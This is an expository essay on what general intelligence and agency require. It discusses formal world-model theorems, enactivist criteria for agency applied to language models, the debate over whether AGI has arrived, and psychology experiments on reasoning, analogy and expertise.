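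The paradox is good evidence that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. It also fits the idea that natural selection gave people elaborate machinery for seeing and moving, which even Fodor regarded as partly modular. It is weaker evidence about reasoning. Years of childhood practice may also explain why walking feels easy, and engineers' progress depends partly on which problems they work on and what data they have. Calling chess easy for computers also relies on some hindsight. LeCun himself recalled that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted a computer champion within ten years, but it took longer.

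LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about learning than their language suggests. In 2026, LeCun argued that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He and his co-authors would replace AGI with a standard based on the speed of adaptation. Hassabis was also defending the capacity to learn, so the two differ mainly over the range of problems used to judge it.

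### A formal definition of a general agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make that range explicit. They consider an agent in a single environment with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent can always get from any state to any other, and it can see exactly which state it is in.

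A simple goal is to reach a particular state, or to perform a particular action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form sequences, and the number of steps in a sequence is its depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

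An agent is general, in this sense, if for every goal of depth n or less:

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

Here P is probability and δ is the permitted failure rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose the best possible robot has a 0.8 probability of getting the machine repaired or reported. If δ is 0.1, our robot must succeed with a probability of at least 0.72. The definition concerns only competence, so it does not require a particular architecture or way of reasoning.

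Richens and colleagues prove that any such agent with n greater than 1 must have learned a world model, by which they mean an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and a δ of 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 must have an estimate within about 0.07 of the true value. At depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.02. Even an agent with a high failure rate needs an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals.

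The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on some pushes but not others, and we ask a robot to commit either to getting it open more than 30 times in 100 pushes or to getting it open 30 times or fewer. A competent robot will choose the likelier outcome. If we repeat the question with 40, 50 and so on, the number at which its choice changes reveals roughly how often the door opens. The robot's way of choosing actions must therefore have already contained this information. But Richens and colleagues prove that for goals an agent must achieve with its very next action, even perfect performance reveals nothing about these probabilities.

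They also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the definition. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate world model from agents that did well on average, and the error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which always fail at something, though the environment was tiny.

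The definition has limits as a standard for people or AI systems. It covers new goals in a familiar environment, so an agent could meet it in a world of 20 states and be helpless anywhere else. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect. The people who settled deserts and oceanic islands had to adapt this way. The original proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which people never can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a version of the result without that assumption.

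Having a world model in this sense also does not settle how a mind is organised. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to many kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that no agent can become general without learning a model. But under the theorem, a robot that has no explicit map and simply reacts to what it senses would also count as having a model if its reactions served enough long-term goals. The theorem is therefore only limited evidence against Brooks's view.

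## Embodied and enactive accounts of cognition and agency

Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations is part of embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on the body and how it senses and acts. Most supporters of the general-purpose and composite views picture the mind as one or more programs that process information from the senses. Many embodied cognition researchers object to this picture, whether it contains one program or many. Some also set conditions for being an agent that they think no current AI system meets.

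### Four kinds of claim

In a narrow sense, the embodied claim is that what an animal can perceive and think depends on the details of its body. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch illustrated it with colour. Most people have three types of colour receptor in the eye and pigeons have more, so two surfaces that look identical to a person may look different to a pigeon. On this view, colours depend on both the light and the kind of body that receives it, so they are neither simply out in the world nor invented by the brain.

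The embedded claim is that people and animals rely on their surroundings to do part of the work of thinking. Brooks's *Intelligence without representation* (1991) described robots with layers of control. One layer steered a robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central map because its sensors could supply the information whenever a layer needed it. Someone can accept the embedded claim and still hold that thinking itself happens in the head.

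Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another person, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, provided that he always has it with him and trusts what it says. Critics reply that the notebook is only a tool that his mind uses.

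Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity of a self-maintaining being dealing with what matters to it. *The Embodied Mind* introduced the name and praised Brooks's robots as "fully enactive". Froese and Ziemke's *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) reports that many researchers would no longer describe the robots that way, because enactivists have since made the biology of living things central to the theory. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) is the main statement of this biological version, and the bacterium described below is its standard example. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a more radical version in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that basic forms of cognition, such as reaching for a cup, involve no content, meaning nothing that could be true or false about the world.

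The extended and enactive claims have nearly opposite consequences for machines. Clark and Chalmers care about the role something plays, not what it is made of. By their reasoning, the notes that a harness (the software around an AI model) stores for the model could be part of the system's memory. Enactivists ask whether the system keeps itself in existence, and stored notes don't help it do that.

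### From self-maintenance to sense-making

A bacterium can swim towards sugar only if it keeps itself alive. Chemical reactions inside the cell turn nutrients into the molecules that compose it, including the enzymes that speed up those reactions and the membrane that encloses them. The membrane stops the molecules from drifting apart, but it would decay if the reactions did not keep renewing it. In the early 1970s, Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana named this circular self-production autopoiesis. Froese and Ziemke find an early form of the idea in Immanuel Kant, who described a living thing, such as a tree, as both cause and effect of itself.

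The cell is constantly at risk of breaking down, which enactivists call precariousness. Because of this risk, some things are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks. Sugar supplies energy and materials, while a poison may damage the membrane. A stone can crumble too, but unlike the cell, it does nothing to maintain itself.

Self-production alone would let a cell live or die, but it would not let the cell respond when conditions were only getting worse. Enactivists therefore add adaptivity, the capacity to detect a harmful trend and counteract it before it becomes fatal. The bacterium swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the flagella reverse their rotation, it tumbles and sets off on a new heading. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so on average it moves towards the source. It only has to respond to changes in that concentration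 as it swims, and does not need to detect where it is or how far it has travelled.

Sugar is just a molecule until an organism needs it. A bacterium that regulates its movements according to its needs turns a chemical difference into a difference between better and worse. Enactivists call this sense-making and regard human thought as a far more elaborate form of it.

Critics doubt that the biology justifies this language. *Living systems*, a philosophical paper that compares enactivism with Maturana's original theory, argues that the dynamics of organisms and their environments do not support the purposes that enactivists read into them. A biochemist could describe every reaction in the cell, and every turn of the flagella, without mentioning what the bacterium ought to do. Enactivists answer that organisms can fail, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. But a critic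 can agree that a cell will disintegrate without sugar and still deny that finding sugar is its goal.

Schlicht and Starzak (2019) raise another problem for enactivists, who have to say what a brain adds if single cells already have cognitive capacities. This question is especially important for human generality, because what people share with bacteria cannot explain why people can do so much more.

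### Three conditions on agency

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have usually taken deliberate human action as their model, which makes simpler kinds of agency hard to describe. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, worked in the other direction. They reviewed definitions from AI, robotics and biology and found a common core, which is that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. From this they derived three conditions:

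1. **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as the bacterium does by producing its own membrane. An observer's decision to treat something as one object is not enough.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its interaction with the environment and not merely subject to outside forces.
3. **Normativity.** The system regulates the interaction according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

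Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system needs all three, and they test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container gives it its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the process is purely physical | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the movements serve no norm | No |
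| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is the source | Yes, the warmth helps keep it alive | No |
| Bacterium using its metabolism to guide its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether something counts as an agent depends on the particular interaction. Someone with a tremor is not an agent with respect to the shaking, but is one when reaching for a glass of water.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state exactly. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether an agent is whatever supplies the energy for a movement. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny adjustments of its wings, and we would still call its flight an action. They then consider whether statistics could reveal which side influences the other. This fails for a person who dives off a cliff, whose fall is almost physically identical to that of someone who slips. They therefore define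 asymmetry by the ability to change the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is asymmetrical because the system changes p, one or more of the conditions, through its own activity over some period T. While the diver stands on the cliff, the rock holds her up. With a few muscle movements, she changes the conditions from standing to falling, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete.

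They also reject definitions that let an observer decide what counts as an individual. We might count a desk, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace" because it suits us, and they think we usually call robots agents for similar reasons. If an agent needed an observer to make it an individual, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because it separates itself from its surroundings whether or not anyone observes it.

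### Neither a central processor nor a set of programs

The enactive account conflicts with both main views of human competence. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that separate modules inside an agent drive it to act, because a part, rather than the agent, would then be the source of the action. They also reject a central controller, because a part that regulated the rest by a fixed rule, whatever state the whole was in, would constrain the agent from outside. In their view, regulation has to come from the whole network of processes.

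In people, that network includes much more than metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a person as a "mesh of habits", where each habit involves the brain, the body and the surroundings, and depends on the other habits to keep going. In an example drawn from their own work, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because she wants the paper to be good, and she wants that because being a philosopher is part of who she is. Her actions sustain that identity as well as her living body.

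Like the composite view, this picture builds competence out of many particular skills, with no all-purpose reasoner to direct them, and gives practice and culture a large part in forming them. But Tooby's "idiot savants" were programs that an engineer could in principle write separately and then combine, whereas enactivists think a habit cannot exist outside the person and setting that sustain it. Brooks's layered robots are closer to the composite view than to enactivism, because each layer does its own job and a designer can add layers one at a time.

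The enactive position still allows for specialised parts. Barandiaran and colleagues describe even the bacterium as dealing with its environment through a specialised system for sensing and swimming, which its metabolism adjusts. They do exclude a part that drives behaviour regardless of the rest of the organism. This counts against Fodor's encapsulated modules, at least as sources of action, but much less against the functional specialisation that Barrett and Kurzban had in mind. Patients like Dejerine's, who could write but could read only letter by letter, also make it hard to deny all separation between skills.

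Enactivists say more about where actions come from than about how widely skills apply. A network of habits might transfer easily to new tasks or hardly at all, and the theory of autopoiesis is consistent with either.

### Why a robot body is not enough

On Froese and Ziemke's enactivist account, an agent must have a body, and its movements must change what it senses. A robot can meet these conditions, but they argue that this is not sufficient for agency because the robot's goals still come from its designer. They also require adaptivity and what they call constitutive autonomy, which means that the system produces and maintains itself.

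They illustrate the difference by asking what happens when the energy runs out. A robot with a flat battery remains the same robot and will work again once charged, whereas a bacterium whose metabolism stops for good soon ceases to be a bacterium. They also borrow a comparison from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who noted that a watchmaker makes the parts of a watch and then assembles them, while a newt grows from a single cell that gradually forms its own organs.

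Froese and Ziemke want AI models that help explain natural minds. They do not conclude that robots are useless or bound to perform badly, and they accept that the missing features might not matter to an engineer. For example, it is convenient for a machine to stay intact when its battery runs down.

### Language models under the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the conditions to large language models and concluded that they are not autonomous agents. A model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text that passes through the model or the trained network, while the hardware would run any other program just as well.

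They also find that the model has no norms of its own. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a measure of error that its developers chose, and a bad answer does not threaten the model's existence. They add that a model does not notice its mistakes until someone prompts it to look. This last piece of evidence is weaker now that developers have trained models to check their own work, but people still chose the standard for what counts as correct.

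However, an outside origin cannot by itself disqualify a norm, since people get many of their norms from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this because a person takes in a social norm, acts on it, and is then affected by success or failure. Errors also affect a language model during training, by changing its network. An enactivist can reply that an external procedure makes these changes, and that once training ends, the model usually keeps no trace of what it processes. That reply depends on how developers currently build these systems, and it would be weaker if models kept learning from their own successes and failures.

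Whether a language model meets the asymmetry condition is harder to judge. On its own, a model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. A harness can supply such notes. It can also have the model draw up a plan, assess its own output, use tools such as a web browser, and exchange messages with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions shift more of the control to the model, so that it partly meets the condition.

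*Defining Agency* gives a reason to take those additions seriously. A robot whose response depends only on what it senses at that moment can still react to the order of past events, because its position can preserve information about them. For example, if it turns left whenever it sees a red light, it will be facing a different way when a green one comes on. A language model uses the text it has already produced in much the same way, by rereading it. If a simple robot's surroundings can serve as its memory, it is hard to dismiss a model as merely reactive on the grounds that its memory is in a file.

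Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", and think it does more than repeat text. They describe its output as "purpose-structured", because the model learned from writing that expressed human purposes, but not purposeful, because nothing matters to the model.

More recent enactive work has kept this assessment and turned to the people who use the systems. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) start from the enactive theory that people make sense of things together, with each person's norms pushing against the other's. A tired friend may disagree with us or change the subject, but a chatbot offers less such resistance. Cuffari et al. suggest that the human therefore has to supply more of the meaning, and they call this "susceptive sense-making" because one side takes up the whole burden.

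Part of their evidence comes from a study of early ChatGPT users' chat logs. When someone opened with a remark such as "this is not a task", a human listener would have waited for more, but the model often gave a long answer immediately, and users learned to word their openings to prevent it. This may have more to do with how early chatbots were trained than with their lack of autonomy, since developers could train a model to wait. Still, if a user steers a conversation and repairs its failures, some of the competence in the transcript belongs to the user, which matters for judging AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, similarly proposes that evaluators study the loops between models, people and institutions instead of isolated outputs. The user's contribution is less of a concern when a system works through a long job alone.

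### Relevance and "large worlds"

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that only organisms are true agents, which is the most ambitious enactive claim about machines. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where problems are vague and most cues are ambiguous or incomplete, so it has to work out what is relevant before it can reason. An algorithm exists in a small world, where its rules and symbols have already defined every problem. They conclude that algorithms never face the problem of relevance.

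This resembles Fodor's puzzle about the late friend. Jaeger and colleagues link the answer to motivation. In their account, something's relevance depends on how it helps or hinders an organism's goals, which ultimately come from the need to stay alive.

The first half of this explanation does not require the second. A move that threatens checkmate is relevant to the goal of winning, whether the player loves chess or a programmer supplied that goal. People also work out what is relevant to goals they do not share, as a lawyer does for a client. A system might therefore be able to tell what is relevant to goals that others gave it.

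The claim about small worlds is also difficult to test. Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms can solve only problems that their rules already encode, "explicitly or implicitly". If "implicitly" includes everything a network has learned from a vast amount of human writing, its small world may be very large. They can also describe any success by such a system as mimicry, since they distinguish simulating a cognitive process from having one. But then their argument concerns what kind of thing the system is and no longer predicts that it will fail at any particular task.

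### Does general intelligence need a body or autonomy?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that current AI systems are generally intelligent. They rejected the objection that these systems cannot be intelligent without bodies, writing that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, as they would a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cited Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it.

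They also denied that intelligence requires autonomy. They compared a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They held that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people happen to have both autonomy and intelligence without one depending on the other.

Several philosophers commented on the Daily Nous blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Their comments were quick remarks, not reviewed papers, but some identify real gaps. Will Conner, who stressed that he was no expert, pointed out that serious critics think a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, but do not demand that it have a human body. He added that Hawking is a poor comparison for a brain in a vat because Hawking was an embodied human being who directed his own life.

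Hawking meets all three enactive conditions. His body maintained itself with medical help, he pursued his own goals, and in later life he controlled his computer by twitching a cheek muscle. Like the gliding bird, he used a tiny movement to direct a much larger process. He had learned to walk, talk and handle objects long before he lost those abilities, so although his case shows that a person can keep an extraordinary intellect with very little movement, it cannot show that a mind could develop without any.

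The brain in a vat has a similar weakness. It is living tissue, and presumably it once had a body. To keep it thinking normally, the vat would have to supply nutrients, hormones and signals that responded to the brain's activity, and an enactivist could reasonably call such a vat a substitute body. The alien is a better example for the argument in *Nature* because we can imagine judging it by its messages alone, but we would probably still assume that it was alive and had a history of dealing with some environment.

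The *Nature* article first described general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismissed demands for motor control as biased towards humans. Daniel Story replied that this definition already uses humans as the standard. If controlling a body is among the cognitive tasks that people perform, the alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent in the article's sense. That depends on whether tasks such as threading a needle or crossing a busy road count as cognitive. Researchers on embodied cognition would say that they do, and Moravec's paradox suggests that such tasks take a great deal of computation.

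Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A big enough look-up table could store a suitable reply to every possible conversation, yet no one would call it intelligent. For conversations of 1,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet, the table would need about 10^1,477 entries, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The table's size does not affect Maudlin's objection, which is one of principle. He argued that we attribute intelligence to other people partly because we know they produce their answers in roughly the way we do, and that taking this into account is not bias.

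The table shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but it leaves open whether a trained network is intelligent. A network far smaller than the table cannot have stored a separate reply to every conversation, so it must produce many of its replies in some other way. Maudlin went further and called language models unintelligent systems that give generally good answers, but his example does not establish that they are unintelligent.

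### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. They too can reject the look-up table, because its entries do not interact, but they see no reason to require a metabolism.

Barandiaran and Almendros disagree with functionalism, but they explain why it makes language models look like agents. For example, someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. A language model can make the same inference from the same forecast, and neither the model nor the person has seen the rain. The model cannot pick up an umbrella, but it could tell someone else to, or close a car window if software connected it to the controls. On the functionalist view, the body supplies inputs and outputs, which can be swapped for others without changing the kind of thinking in between.

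Enactivists answer that producing an output is not enough to count as acting. A person who reaches for a bicycle acts, but a person blown towards it by the wind does not, even if they end up in the same place. Functionalists can accept this distinction and explain it by the person's intentions, which are also states with a causal role. A system that represents a goal, compares it with the present situation and chooses steps to reduce the difference is unlike the person blown by the wind. The two sides then disagree about whether the goal must arise from the system's own need to survive.

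### Intelligence, agency or life

The bacterium meets all three enactive conditions but can do only a few things. The language model can write software and discuss philosophy, yet according to Barandiaran and Almendros it fails at least two of the conditions. So the conditions do not measure breadth of competence, and having many abilities does not show that a system meets them.

Researchers also use words such as "agency" in incompatible ways. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence", because he treats agency as the ability to act without direct external control. The oracle in the *Nature* commentary is almost the opposite, an intelligence that never acts on its own initiative. The formal definition by Richens and colleagues instead measures how reliably an agent achieves goals, even if someone else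 set them.

Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the enactive conditions for agency simply describe life. They consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they leave open the possibility of self-maintaining systems that have no metabolism. Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, reserve true agency for organisms. A robot whose memory decayed unless it kept itself charged would have something at stake, and Barandiaran and colleagues might have to count it as at least a step towards an agent. But the threat of decay would not make it better at solving problems. The enactive conditions therefore seem to concern whether a system acts on its own behalf, rather than the breadth of its abilities.

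Even that distinction may depend on who is describing the system. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that an adequate theory should place agency among the causes of what happens and show that we cannot explain organisms without it. The second requirement is hard to meet for the bacterium, because biochemists can explain its swimming in considerable detail without calling it an agent.

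Autonomy could still affect intelligence indirectly. People notice problems and decide which ones deserve attention, as well as solving them. Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them flexibly. Unlike the requirement of self-maintenance, this ability could be tested by putting a system in an unfamiliar setting with only a vague instruction and seeing whether it works out what needs doing. If systems without needs of their own kept failing such tests while doing well on clearly defined tasks, that would be evidence that the enactive account bears on intelligence as well as agency.

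## Experiments on reasoning, analogy and the transfer of skill

If people reason with general-purpose mechanisms, they should find a problem roughly equally hard whatever its subject. Psychologists have often tested this with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If a card has a vowel, then its number is even."

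The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K doesn't matter because the rule concerns only vowels, and neither does the 4, because consonants can have even numbers too. Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, only around 10% of people typically get such puzzles right.

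Experimenters can replace the letters and numbers with any other content and keep the logical form "If P, then Q", so the cards that could break the rule are always P and not-Q. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) describes a 1972 British experiment in which people pretended to be postal workers checking whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp. Of these people, 81% chose the right cards, but only 15% did so with letters and numbers. The postal version did not help American students, or younger British people who were less familiar with a similar rule that the post office had abolished. Some psychologists concluded that people solved the postal version by remembering envelopes with too little postage.

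### Cheating on an exchange

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued instead that cooperation for mutual benefit could not have evolved unless people could detect cheats, who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. Natural selection should therefore have produced a procedure that checks anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not given what they owe. Because the things our ancestors exchanged kept changing, the procedure should work even for unfamiliar goods.

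She invented rules from fictitious cultures to separate this idea from the effect of familiarity. One was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that a man had to earn by getting a tattoo. In another, men with and without tattoos lived in different places, and perhaps ate what grew nearby. Only the first story made the rule an exchange. Two groups of 24 Harvard students each solved four kinds of puzzle, and the table gives the percentage who chose P and not-Q.

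| Kind of rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description, about travel | 46% | 38% |

Cosmides ran two further experiments to test whether the exchange story had simply helped people to think logically. She reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logical answer was now to check the men who have tattoos and the men who do not eat cassava. Someone looking for cheats would still check the men who eat cassava and the men without tattoos. In the two experiments, 67% and 75% of students chose the potential cheats, and only one student out of 48 gave the logical answer.

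These students were clearly not applying formal logic to the words of the rule. But they had learned from the story that eating cassava required a tattoo, so they may have ignored the odd wording and enforced the rule they thought was meant. They could have done this with a general understanding of rules and stories. Cosmides also acknowledged that her experiments did not test whether the procedure was innate or learned.

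### Permissions and precautions

Cheng and Holyoak argued that people reason with schemas, sets of rules that they learn from everyday life. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, place these between formal logic, which ignores content, and memories of particular cases. The permission schema has four rules:

1. If someone is going to take the action, they must meet the condition.
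2. If they are not going to take the action, they need not meet the condition.
3. If they meet the condition, they may take the action.
4. If they do not meet the condition, they must not take the action.

Suppose the law requires drinkers to be over 18. Under the first rule, we check the age of anyone drinking beer, and under the fourth, we check what a 16-year-old is drinking. Under the other two, we ignore people drinking cola and people over 18. We can make the logically correct choice this way without any knowledge of logic, and the same method applies to many rules that involve no exchange.

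Cheng and Holyoak gave people an abstract permission rule, that one must satisfy "precondition P" before taking "action A". On this rule 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% on a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission puzzle had stated its rule twice in different words, and that everyone remembers having to meet conditions. She reported further experiments in which permission rules helped people only when the rules involved a benefit and a cost.

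Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied in *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*, arguing that her comparison was unfair. The exchange story gave people a reason to distrust the men they were checking, while the other story described law-abiding people. The exchange story also asked participants to enforce an established rule, while the other asked them to find out whether a suspected rule was true.

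They then ran their own experiment with an invented tribe who believed that spirits roamed at night. When the story said that members of the tribe tied a free piece of volcanic rock around the ankle for protection, 86% of participants chose correctly, the same percentage as when a priest charged a large sum for the rock. Only 28% did so when the story gave no reason for wearing it. With an abstract rule about taking precautions, 62% chose correctly. Wearing a free rock involves no exchange, so these results contradict Cosmides's claim that only exchange rules, among realistic ones, had a strong and reliable effect.

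Evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, later proposed a second specialised system, for dealing with hazards. Avoiding danger was certainly important to our ancestors, but a theory will be hard to refute if it adds a new system whenever people find another kind of rule easy to reason about. It needs independent evidence that the two systems are separate.

### Patient R.M.

*Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) reports such evidence from a patient known as R.M. A bicycle accident at age 25 had damaged the front of his brain and both temporal lobes. The damage also cut off both amygdalae, structures involved in emotion and social judgment, from their main input. He scored in the normal range on intelligence tests.

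The researchers gave R.M. 18 puzzles about exchanges and 23 about precautions. The two sets had the same logical form and almost the same average length. A group of 37 people without brain damage did about equally well on both, solving 70% of the exchange puzzles and 71% of the precaution puzzles. R.M. solved 70% of the precaution puzzles but only 39% of the exchange puzzles. Two other patients with extensive damage to overlapping areas showed no such gap. One solved 83% of the exchange puzzles and 85% of the precaution puzzles, and the other solved every puzzle.

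This is hard to explain if people use the same permission schema for both kinds of rule, because damage to that schema should impair reasoning about both. But the evidence comes from one patient, and Stone and colleagues accept that a patient with the opposite pattern of impairment would greatly strengthen the case.

It is also uncertain whether R.M. had lost a program for detecting cheats. He had difficulty understanding other people's thoughts and feelings too, and solving an exchange puzzle requires some grasp of what each side wants. *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, a brain-imaging study by Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, found that reasoning about exchanges engaged areas associated with understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions did not. R.M. might therefore have lost part of a broader social ability. That would still support the composite view, but with fewer and broader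 programs than Cosmides proposed.

### Relevance

In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed an explanation that involved neither a cheat detector nor a permission schema. They argued that people choose the cards that seem relevant, and that relevance depends on how people understand the rule and what they expect to learn from it. The original puzzle makes people think of vowels paired with even numbers, while a law about drinking makes them think of under-age drinkers, who happen to be the P and not-Q case.

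On this account, a purely descriptive rule should become easy to test if the exception is easy to imagine and worth finding, and Sperber and his colleagues reported that it did. For example, a pharmacist who hears that every pill in a batch is safe will naturally think of a harmful one. She will want to test pills from the batch and find out where any harmful pills came from.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) defended separate systems for exchanges and hazards against this account. Supporters of a cheat detector also cite later experiments in which people did not search for violations that were accidental or brought the violator no benefit. These results are a problem for the permission schema, since an accidental violation still breaks the rule, but less of a problem for the relevance account, since an accident may seem less worth finding. However, the relevance account is difficult to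 test because it can explain almost any result after the fact.

The effect of content also does not show that a specialised program evolved. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that AI language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. These models have no evolved cheat detector, so a general training procedure applied to human writing can produce sensitivity to content, though people may acquire theirs in another way.

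### Using one problem to solve another

Studies of analogy test whether people apply what they know about one subject to another. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

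Participants had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so he divided his army into small groups that arrived along different roads at the same time. Kilov (2026) recounts in *Emergence is Overrated* that only 3 of 15 people thought of converging rays when the experimenters presented this story as part of a memory task. Perhaps only one of the three had noticed the analogy without prompting. In another experiment without a hint, between 35% and 43% succeeded. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76% in another found at least part of the solution.

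The hint contained no information about tumours or rays, so people who succeeded with it could transfer an idea from war to medicine, but they rarely thought of doing so unprompted. This supports Pinker's reply to Fodor that common sense connects distant facts much less well than science does. It also suggests that people can have a general ability to compare two subjects and still tend to recall ideas from the subject at hand.

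Finding the right analogy is sometimes not enough to solve a problem. In a 1991 study by Laura Novick and Holyoak, students learned to solve a problem about arranging plants in a garden, then tried a problem about arranging a marching band that used the same mathematics. Even when the researchers told them which numbers in the two problems corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded. Kilov argues that people need knowledge of a subject both to recognise an analogy and to adapt the solution.

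### The limits of short tasks

Most of Cosmides's students finished all four puzzles in about ten minutes. Outside a laboratory, people can return to a problem the next day, draw a diagram or ask a friend, and they may hear a useful analogy many times before they need it. If people fail to think of the fortress analogy within a few minutes, this shows what they do readily rather than the most they can do.

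However, lack of effort does not fully explain the poor results on card puzzles. According to Stone and colleagues, people do badly on descriptive rules even when the rules are familiar, when they have been taught logic, or when they have an incentive to do well.

Short tasks are very useful for changing one thing, such as the story around a rule, and seeing what difference it makes. They are much less useful for finding out where an ability came from, because any adult has had years of experience with bargains, permissions and dangers. They also can't be used to measure how much of everyday competence depends on each mechanism, because few everyday decisions are much like choosing between four cards.

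### The narrowness of expertise

Short tasks are less of a concern in studies of experts, who have had years to develop their skills. Kilov gathers many studies in which experts' advantage disappeared after a small change to the task. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess experts remembered positions from real games much better than other players did, but that most of this advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The experts' advantage came from knowing familiar patterns rather than from having a better memory in general.

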